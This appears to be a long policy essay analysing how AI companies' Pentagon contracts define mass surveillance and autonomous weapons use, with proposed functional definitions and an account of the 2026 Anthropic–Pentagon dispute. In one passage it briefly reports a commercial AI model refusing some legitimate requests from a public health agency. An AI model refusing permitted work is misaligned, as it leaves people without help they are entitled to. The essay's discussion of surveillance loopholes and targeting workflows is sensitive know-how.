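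The opening words of the March clause, "Consistent with applicable laws", could be the most damaging. EFF argues that the government does not think complying with these laws means refraining from domestic surveillance, so a Pentagon lawyer could read the clause as banning only surveillance that the laws already forbid. OpenAI could fairly answer that the clause would then add nothing, because the contract already permits only lawful purposes. Courts dislike readings that make a term pointless, as the Fifth Circuit showed in *Serta*. Still, the drafters could have avoided the dispute by deleting the opening words.

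Critics most often attack the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Laperruque uses the prayer app as an example. A buyer interested in foreigners would expect to receive many Americans' records, yet arguably would not be tracking Americans intentionally. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thought the March text was an improvement but that the word still left a very wide opening. Without some such word, an analyst who came across one American's name by accident would breach the contract. But the drafters could have protected the analyst by excusing only accidents, not results that everyone expected.

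Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, suggested that a lawyer looking for a way out would argue that "the Department understands" is weaker than "this limitation prohibits". The wording may be less risky than he thinks. Under section 201 of the *Restatement*, a party that knows what the other side takes a term to mean can be held to that meaning, and here the Department has put its understanding in writing. The wording would matter more if the Department later said its understanding had changed.

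It remains unclear what "tracking", "surveillance" and "monitoring" cover. Carson told The Intercept that the Pentagon probably would not count building files on private citizens from government and commercial databases as surveillance. FISA's definition of electronic surveillance supports him, because it concerns acquiring communications and installing devices. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could also imply continued activity, which would exclude a single question about who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight. Laperruque counters that the clause expressly mentions the "use" of purchased information, which suggests that analysis counts, but he thinks the text leaves the matter unresolved.

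"Identifiable" is also open to dispute, because brokers often sell location records under random device numbers instead of names. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 percent of people in phone data covering 1.5 million users. By that measure most location records are identifiable, but a buyer could say it never looked up the names.

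OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. Laperruque calls this a meaningful limit but asks what stops those agencies from having another part of the Pentagon run a task for them. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had an active contract with Cyber Command at the time. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, though one officer has traditionally led both it and the NSA. A limit that names organizations lets other organizations do the same work.

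### "Mass surveillance of Americans"

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans". That phrase is easy for the public to understand but hard to apply.

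"Mass" could refer to the number of people, the amount of data about each, or the lack of individually chosen targets. The several hundred people in case A, whose movements an agency reconstructs from purchased phone records, might not count as a mass in any of these senses, because the agency has a list of names. If 50 offices each had a similar list, together they would be following well over 10,000 people, but each office could say that its own project was targeted.

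Limiting a surveillance restriction to "Americans" creates both a moral and a practical problem. FISA's term "U.S. person" covers citizens and permanent residents but not an engineer living in Ohio on a work visa, whom the Fourth Amendment generally protects. Phone records also show where people are, not their citizenship. A drafter could avoid much of both problems by protecting everyone in the United States, as well as citizens and permanent residents abroad.

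It is hard to justify giving foreigners no protection. Anthropic argued in its emails to the Pentagon that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that its model might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The second argument applies equally to a farmer in Pakistan. A better argument for treating foreigners differently is that a government has far more power over people at home, and one that can watch all its critics could become very hard to vote out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about this danger. But the same reasoning would protect French residents from a French agency, so it supports a ban on governments surveilling their own populations rather than a special rule for Americans.

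The phrase is probably narrower because intelligence agencies exist to conduct foreign surveillance, and a company that bans it cannot sell to them. Anthropic's public usage policy protects any "person", so the company gave up protecting foreigners to work with the military.

### The phrase on bulk data

According to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), Amodei objected to "all lawful uses" because American law permits domestic surveillance. Fortune (2026) reports that he was particularly worried that AI could combine harmless public data into a portrait of any American. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data" from the draft contract. The Decoder quotes him as calling this the single line that exactly matched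 the scenario Anthropic feared most.

This is one side's account, written in anger, but other reporting is consistent with it. According to press reports summarized by The Decoder, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, wanted to be able to process unclassified commercial data, including location data and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use its model on classified FISA material if the Pentagon promised not to use it on unclassified commercial data. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Michael's explanation that Anthropic wanted to cut the military off from "any *PUBLIC* database" and that this would harm readiness.

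If Amodei's account is right, the Pentagon would accept a ban on mass surveillance as long as it didn't explicitly cover the analysis of bulk data. Its lawyers presumably thought the general ban still allowed that analysis, so the specific wording had an effect that the broad label did not. The request does not prove that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans, because an overbroad phrase could also have blocked ordinary work, such as checking suppliers against company registers.

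Deleting the phrase on bulk data would have left Anthropic worse off than never proposing it, because in a later dispute over an ambiguous ban, the Pentagon could show that the parties had considered the phrase and removed it. So a provider that proposes specific words should be prepared to keep them or replace them with words that cover the same activity.

On March 2, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's wording on commercially acquired data, days after it had reportedly rejected Anthropic's phrase. Public pressure may explain the change, or the difference in wording may. Anthropic's phrase apparently concerned an activity, while OpenAI's sentence requires the activity to be "deliberate". A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

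### A definition by function

A functional definition describes what an activity does and to whom. The history above suggests what it should contain. The following draft uses five elements:

*Surveillance means any use of the model that contributes to finding or inferring where identifiable people go, whom they associate with, what they believe or how they live, if the project examines records about more than 100 people in any 12 months. The source of the records does not matter, nor does it matter whether the customer makes one request or many. A use is covered if the customer knew, or should have foreseen, that it would have this result.*

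The first element, the number of people, replaces "mass" and counts everyone whose records the system examines, not only those it reports. Otherwise an agency could search a whole city's messages for one dissident and claim to have surveilled one person. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, and some customers will aim just below it, as with Nvidia's chips. Counting people by project makes this harder, because two lists belong to the same project if their results end up together or serve the same purpose.

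The second element, inference about individuals, addresses Michael's complaint about public databases. It excludes uses such as an army comparing suppliers' prices in a company register, which reveals nothing about how anybody lives. "Identifiable" should include anyone the customer could identify with information it holds or can readily get, so that removing names from a location file does not take it outside the definition.

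The remaining elements deal with the loopholes the agencies used. Since the source does not matter, the customer gains nothing by buying data, using public data, or having collected it earlier while targeting someone else. Counting many requests as one use answers the argument that a single question is not tracking. The foreseeability test replaces "intentionally", so it would be enough that the buyer of the prayer-app data would know Americans were probably in it.

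Case A involves several hundred people, well over the limit of 100, and the agency's questions concern where each person sleeps and how often they visit a clinic. It does not matter that the agency bought the records or that each question is small. The agency's own software files the answers under people's names, so it can hardly say that the profiles were unforeseeable. Case A is therefore surveillance, even if the agency calls it "data analysis".

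The table compares how the wordings apply to case A and to a harder variant, in which the agency has no list of names and asks once which phones in a city visited a mosque.

| Wording | Case A | One search of a whole city |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | Probably allowed: purchased records may not be "private", and the list of names is a constraint | Probably allowed, because purchased records may not be "private" |
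| OpenAI, March | Probably banned if the people are Americans | Disputed, because one search may not be "tracking" |
| Anthropic, military customers | Disputed, because several hundred people may not be "mass" | Probably banned if analyzing bought data is "surveillance" |
| Functional definition | Banned | Banned |

OpenAI's March wording handles case A better than its critics' general tone suggests, because the agency follows named people for months, which must be deliberate. The functional definition settles only what "surveillance" means. The provider would still have to learn that the agency's software was filing the answers, which it cannot tell from the questions alone.

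The agency might next ask the model only for code that matches phones to addresses, and then run the code itself. The words "contributes to" cover this if the agency should have foreseen the result. They also broaden the definition, since a programmer who asks for help with a general-purpose database might contribute to surveillance years later. The foreseeability condition protects that programmer, but not one who already knows what the agency does.

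### Legitimate work the definition might catch

As written, the definition covers fraud detection. A bank that looks for stolen cards examines millions of people's purchases, which show where they go and how they live. An exception could let an AI provider's customers analyze their own records of the people they serve, to provide or protect that service. A phone company might then claim that profiling its subscribers for the police protects its network, so the exception should not apply when the results go to anyone else, except in reports the law requires. It should also not let a government agency reuse records that people gave it for another purpose.

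Epidemiology is easier, as long as the results concern groups. A health agency that uses phone data to estimate how many people left a district during an outbreak learns nothing about any identifiable person, provided the groups are large enough. Contact tracing identifies people, so the agency would need their consent or a negotiated exception. The exception should address reuse of the data. Singapore's government promised to use data from its Covid-19 tracing app only for contact tracing, but it disclosed in January 2021 that the police could get the data for criminal investigations. Filters can also block health work even when the written policy allows the work. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, and according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic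 then worked to fix the problem.

Journalism is harder to separate from surveillance, because reporters sometimes do what intelligence agencies do. In 2019 The New York Times analyzed a leaked file of over 50 billion location points from the phones of more than 12 million Americans and identified some of them. That investigation meets every element of the definition. A security firm that publishes a newsletter could easily claim an exception for "journalism". An exception based on function could require that the work be for publication and that nobody use the unpublished data against the people in it. For projects on that scale, a provider could also ask reporters to get approval in advance, though many would reasonably refuse to describe an unpublished investigation to a technology company.

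The definition excludes a mountain rescue team searching for a lost hiker because the team follows one person, but it excludes a stalker for the same reason. A provider would therefore need to keep a separate ban on tracking individuals without consent, with an exception for emergencies.

Foreign intelligence is the hardest case for a provider that wants government customers. Anyone who uses a model to search section 702 data should foresee that it will examine many Americans' messages, so the definition bans most such work even when the target is foreign. An intelligence agency would call that unworkable. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that language models erode the rules protecting Americans in this area, so she would probably welcome the ban. A provider that disagrees with her, as Anthropic apparently did when it offered its model for FISA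 material, can write an exception naming the legal authority and the permitted searches. Employees and the public could then debate that exception, whereas a definition that relies on the word "intentionally" can allow the same work without anyone noticing.

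## Defining weapons use and human control

The definition of surveillance above depends on what a customer does with the model, whatever the customer calls it. Treaty negotiators faced a similar problem because many chemicals that armies have used as weapons also have industrial uses. They addressed it in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and which nearly every country has joined. Governments have no comparable agreement on autonomous weapons, so AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon rely on phrases about human judgment and control that the two sides can read differently.

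### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill people or animals, temporarily incapacitate them or permanently harm them through its action on life processes. Every such chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and peaceful uses such as farming and medicine.

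Pen makers use thiodiglycol in ballpoint ink, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in a single step. An ink company that keeps a few tonnes and sells a matching amount of ink has a permitted purpose and a suitable quantity. If it stocks 500 tonnes and sells hardly any ink, the quantity doesn't fit the stated purpose, regardless of how the barrels are labeled.

Because the definition names no chemicals, it covers new ones as soon as someone makes them. In 2018, attackers poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, did not include Novichoks until member states added them to the strictest one in 2019, but the attack was still a use of a chemical weapon. The schedules determine what governments declare and where inspectors look, so leaving a chemical off them weakens inspection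 but does not make its use as a weapon legal.

An AI provider could divide its policy the same way, with a general ban on certain purposes and a separate list for its classifiers and reviewers. A customer who studied the list would learn what the provider looks for but could not argue that unlisted uses are allowed. The drawback is that inspectors monitor unlisted chemicals much less closely. Chlorine is not on the schedules because water companies everywhere need it, and international investigators could not establish that Syrian forces had used it as a weapon until after the attacks.

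A broad definition does not always prevail over the ordinary meaning of the term it defines. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Carol Anne Bond had spread irritant chemicals on the door knob, car and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. The federal statute copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition, which exempts peaceful purposes, and revenge is not one. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Six justices read the statute as not covering a local assault, partly because nobody would ordinarily call those chemicals a chemical weapon. The other three thought the words plainly covered Bond but that Congress had no power to punish the act. A provider that defines "weapons use" to include tasks far from any weapon can expect an arbitrator to narrow the definition too.

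The weakest part of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the exemption for law enforcement, a term it does not define. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theater, and Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into the hall before storming it. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all of them from the chemicals. Using the same aerosol in battle would have been illegal, but Russia could describe the operation as law enforcement.

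Member states argued about such chemicals for years. In December 2021, 19 years after the siege, they decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes. Russia voted against the decision, which did not define "law enforcement" or address other ways of delivering the chemicals.

Exceptions in an AI policy for "defensive" or "decision support" uses would lead to the same kind of argument, and a provider has no conference of member states to settle it. The test of type and quantity is worth borrowing. In case B, a model ranks targets for a drone operator, and the drone maker calls the feature decision support. A product that only informs a commander does not need a button that launches an attack, or hundreds of ranked targets an hour. The provider can point to either of these without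 proving what the drone maker intended.

### The Pentagon's directive

American policy on autonomous weapons is mainly in a Department of Defense directive first issued in 2012. The current contracts refer to the updated version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

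As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who determines it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats have defended this vagueness by arguing that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. Such vagueness is reasonable in guidance to officers who answer to the department that issued it, but in a contract it lets the customer decide what its own promise means.

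This matters most when software ranks targets. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous system includes software that identifies potential targets, cues them to operators and prioritizes the ones selected, as long as an operator keeps control of the decision to select. The drone maker in case B would say that its operators select targets by pressing the button. A critic could reply that the directive defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which the software has already done by the time an operator looks at the screen. The text supports both readings and sets no minimum for how much deciding the operator must do.

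The distinction can also depend on a setting. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though the company's chief executive said they still needed an operator's consent to attack. The customer could presumably remove that step without buying a different drone. Even when a person does choose the target, that choice can become outdated before the attack. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security raises the case of a swarm that arrives 20 minutes later, after the formation has scattered, and starts searching for individual tanks.

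In other ways the directive is broader than the companies' wording. It covers the design of weapons and the use of non-lethal force, including force that involves no physical impact, although it excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Formal development usually starts after a preliminary design review, so engineers could have a model write much of the targeting software before those officials see the project.

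Several categories do not need the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment instead of people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. In 2023, experts told Breaking Defense that the new version had clarified the process without imposing major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

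The directive's wording can also change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's use of AI, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defense bill in June that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would stop the Pentagon from dropping the phrase on its own, but it could still decide what the phrase means.

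People may also fail to follow a policy. A congressional watchdog reported in October that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects the watchdog surveyed included weapons that recognize targets.

### What the companies' clauses leave open

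OpenAI tells the public that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract wording it published bans using the system to "independently direct" them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons generally requires human judgment, which Just Security notes does not oblige operators to be in constant control. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that no policy requires "human control" and that the ban never applies. OpenAI could answer that the parties must have intended the clause to have some effect, and that the next sentence of the contract cites the directive.

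Even on OpenAI's reading, a model does not "independently" direct a weapon if it ranks targets for someone else to approve or writes targeting code. OpenAI says the contract preserves the policies that existed when the parties signed it, but the ban refers to "Department policy" without a date. The directive's 2023 date appears in a separate sentence about testing.

OpenAI relies partly on running its models in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Astral Codex Ten objects that an AI in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) gives some support to each side. Today's drones depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam, so a model in the cloud could not fly them reliably. But the paper mainly argues that the important decisions are moving to software that combines sensor feeds and assigns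 targets to a whole fleet, and that software does not have to run on a drone.

Google's classified agreement comes closer to case B. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* (2026), the contract states that the military "should not" use the system for autonomous weapons, a category that includes target selection, or for mass surveillance at home. The sentence ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". Naming target selection is an improvement because the drone maker could no longer say that only the final command matters. However, The Next Web considers "should not" advisory, "appropriate" is undefined, and the agreement reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. The oversight condition may also apply to mass surveillance, in which case the contract allows mass surveillance with appropriate human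 supervision.

Anthropic's restriction for military customers was on "lethal autonomous warfare". Because of the word "lethal", it doesn't cover a drone that autonomously fires rubber bullets into a crowd. "Autonomous" lets the drone maker in case B argue that its drones are exempt because operators press buttons. "Warfare" may not cover a border patrol or the police. The restriction also concerns conduct in war, so a contractor could say that it allows designing the weapon beforehand. Anthropic's public policy, which names targeting software, is much stricter on all these points.

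The reason Anthropic gave the Pentagon for its restriction may become less persuasive as models improve. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. Astral Codex Ten gives another reason that does not depend on accuracy. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as an order to fire on protesters, and a ruler whose weapons obey automatically has less to fear. A provider that shares this concern should say so in the policy, because an arbitrator who knows only about the reliability concern might accept good test results as a reason to read the ban narrowly.

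### Offensive and defensive weapons

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote in an email to Anthropic's chief executive that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web. Exempting defense, an obvious way to narrow a weapons ban, depends on that distinction.

Most weapons can't be cleanly classified as offensive or defensive. The US Navy introduced the Phalanx gun to shoot down missiles approaching its ships, and later versions can also fire at small boats with people in them. Similarly, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", and the same rules about civilians apply to both. An exception for "defensive weapons" would therefore let a customer describe nearly any weapon as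 defensive.

The Pentagon distinguishes between defensive and offensive uses. Its directive exempts supervised systems from senior review when they protect a base or a ship from a sudden attack and fire only at equipment. The exemption makes sense because an officer may not have time to approve every shot. If a ship detects a missile 20 kilometers away flying at 300 meters a second, it has about 67 seconds before impact. If ten missiles arrive together, an officer who had to approve every shot would have less than seven seconds for each. A drafter can use the exemption's conditions without the word "defensive".

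### A definition by task and control

CSIS proposes defining autonomous weapons to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs in a munition or commands one. CSIS wants the United States to adopt such systems faster, so it is not trying to restrict them. Its definition works well against the claim that software is not a weapon, but less well for case B, because a single press of a button is arguably human intervention.

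The following draft separates the task from the quality of the human decision:

*Weapons use means using the model to detect, select or rank people or property for attack, or to order, guide or carry out an attack, if the customer knew or should have foreseen that result. It includes building a system specifically designed for these tasks. An attack is any use of force against people or property, lethal or not, in offense or defense.*

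*Where the provider permits a weapons use, a person must approve each attack. The approval counts only if that person has enough time and information to judge the target independently of the model, and can refuse without penalty. It covers only the target that the person saw. If the person does not answer, there must be no attack.*

*The customer does not need separate approval to destroy an incoming or buried munition, if nobody is aboard it and a supervisor can stop the system.*

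A provider that wants no involvement in weapons can use the first paragraph alone and ban everything it covers, but one that sells to armies needs all three paragraphs. The four tasks, detecting, selecting, ranking and engaging, cover the steps from noticing an object to attacking it, so the definition still applies when a customer uses the model only for an early step. The words "for attack" exclude a contractor's scheduling of fuel trucks and satellite analysis for a report on refugees. The foreseeability condition excludes a programmer whose general image-recognition code is later used in a drone.

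The condition about information matters as much as the one about time. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado jet and killed both crew members, because the system had classified the plane as an incoming missile. According to the British investigation, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the person who formally made the decision had almost nothing to go on except the system's classification.

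The accident also shows the main risk in the exception for munitions. The system had classified its target as a missile, which the exception would allow it to fire at. Requiring the customer to show how often its system misidentifies aircraft as missiles would reduce this risk but not remove it. Requiring a ship's crew to approve ten shots in 67 seconds instead would probably lead to more deaths.

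An operator with a reject button still has little power to refuse if commanders demand an explanation for every rejection and none for approvals, or if a rejected target returns to the top of the list a minute later. The rule about silence stops a system from counting a busy operator's failure to respond as consent.

### Case B at 400 targets an hour

Ranking targets is one of the four tasks, so case B is a weapons use even though the model never issues the command to fire. Whether a provider that allows some weapons uses would also allow this one depends on the operators.

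Suppose two operators approve 400 targets an hour between them. Each handles 200, which leaves at most 18 seconds per target to read the description, search the picture for civilians and decide. If each rests for 15 minutes in the hour, that falls to 13.5 seconds. If both must check every target, each has nine seconds, even without breaks. The operators in case B usually press a button within a few seconds, which is less time than they have.

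Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system had marked for bombing in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was male. He reported that they did this knowing the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets.

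The operators also see only the highest-ranked target, so they cannot compare it with the others or tell why the model put it first. The model worked from a text description that other software had written. If that software described a farm truck as a rocket launcher, the model would rank it highly, and an operator who trusted the ranking would approve the target.

Case B therefore fails the conditions on time and information, and the provider should treat it as prohibited targeting. The drone maker could meet the time condition by hiring more operators or attacking fewer targets. If a proper check takes two minutes, 400 targets an hour require 800 minutes of checking, or 14 operators. Two operators could check 60 targets an hour. To meet the information condition, operators would also need the original video, a map of nearby civilian sites and some explanation of the ranking.

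An auditor can test whether the power to refuse is real by comparing the number of targets operators refused with the number that were wrong. Suppose the operators refused two of the 400 targets ranked in an hour, and a later review finds that 5 percent of the 400, or 20, were wrong. The operators caught at most two of the mistakes, and the drones attacked at least 18 wrong targets. The army could run the same test in training by inserting targets it knows to be wrong and counting how many the operators reject.

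The table compares the definition with the existing wordings and includes three further cases: a drone that fires rubber bullets without approval, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles under supervision, and a model used to write targeting code.

| Wording | Case B | Rubber bullets | Missile defense | Targeting code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably allowed as semi-autonomous | Needs senior approval | Allowed without senior review | Needs no senior review in early design |
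| OpenAI, Pentagon contract | Probably allowed | Disputed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Google, reported | Disputed, because "appropriate" is undefined | Disputed | Probably allowed | Disputed |
| Anthropic, military customers | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Functional definition | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Allowed only if the finished system meets the conditions |

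A fixed minimum, such as 60 seconds for each target, would be easier to check than "enough time", but customers could design around it, as Nvidia did with its chips. For example, the screen could lock the approval button for 60 seconds while showing the operator five targets at once. A limit on how many targets each operator handles in an hour would be harder to get around. The provider can count ranking requests if it runs the model, but only the customer knows how many operators are on duty. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic had no direct view of how the military used Claude, so it would have needed both figures from the customer.

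Voice control is a harder case for the definition. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. The Next Web reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google cited a lack of resources. Turning "attack that truck" into a command is a weapons use under the draft, because the model helps to order the attack. But the commander has picked the truck, so if commanders also confirm the target before the drones act, such a product could meet the conditions more easily than case B, in which the tool advises a hurried operator.

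The military has a serious objection to these conditions. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single small drone strike in Ukraine and sees software as the only way to reduce that number. The White House says AI enables precise operations that minimize harm to civilians. If a model ranked targets wrongly 1 percent of the time and a tired soldier misjudged them 5 percent of the time, requiring the soldier to reconsider each target could lead to more errors.

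Whether a provider should permit automated targeting depends partly on evidence about its accuracy in combat, which the army has and the provider usually lacks. If that evidence is good, a provider could reasonably permit it for some kinds of target, such as unoccupied equipment far from any town. The provider should then state that permission openly in the contract, along with the error rate it relied on. Calling the arrangement human control because somebody presses a button every 18 seconds would hide the decision from the provider's employees and the public.

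## Who decides what a clause means

A rule that operators must have "enough time" to judge a target depends on who decides how much is enough. If the army decides, it may settle on 18 seconds. Interpretive authority is the power to decide whether a given use falls under a clause. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 suggests that this power can matter more than the wording. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons, then within hours agreed with OpenAI to limits on the same two subjects. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that the key difference was who would interpret the limits.

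### The dispute in 2026

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add it to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Such a clause lets the customer use a model for anything the law allows, even if the provider's policy forbids it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

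On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, made the demand general policy. In a memo, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints", which Tillipman reads as covering a model's filters and refusals as well as contract terms.

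Over the following weeks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

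Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced its agreement that night, and The Intercept reports that Google and xAI also reached agreements covering classified networks.

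Hegseth issued the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) defines the risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it.

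The reasons came largely from a memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. He objected that Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, had become hostile in the press and could alter the model's behavior. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

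Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin sided with the company in a preliminary ruling on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the military buys AI during a war.

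On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it the advance notice and hearing that due process requires. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

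Her ruling did not restore Claude to the Pentagon's systems, because the FASCSA designation still stood. The Pentagon had refused in June to reconsider it, and on September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company is a supply chain risk if it may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, whatever its motives. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber".

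The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years despite the company's public advocacy and acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. That timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the exclusion, but it does not explain why Hegseth told contractors to end even their civilian dealings with Anthropic, which went much further than replacing a supplier.

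Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written FASCSA to stop sabotage and deception, and that it did not apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

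On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force until the court acts.

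### Three ways to allocate the decision

Anthropic wanted two exceptions that would apply even if the government considered the use lawful. This is not unusual, according to *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, also by Tillipman, in Washington Technology. Contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and when an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the vendor's standard terms are the starting point.

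The Pentagon had a more specific complaint about how Anthropic's exceptions would work. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the bans. If he described the offer correctly, this is a serious objection, because an officer in combat can hardly wait for a company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic also had few ways to police its bans. Claude Gov, the military version, gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores.

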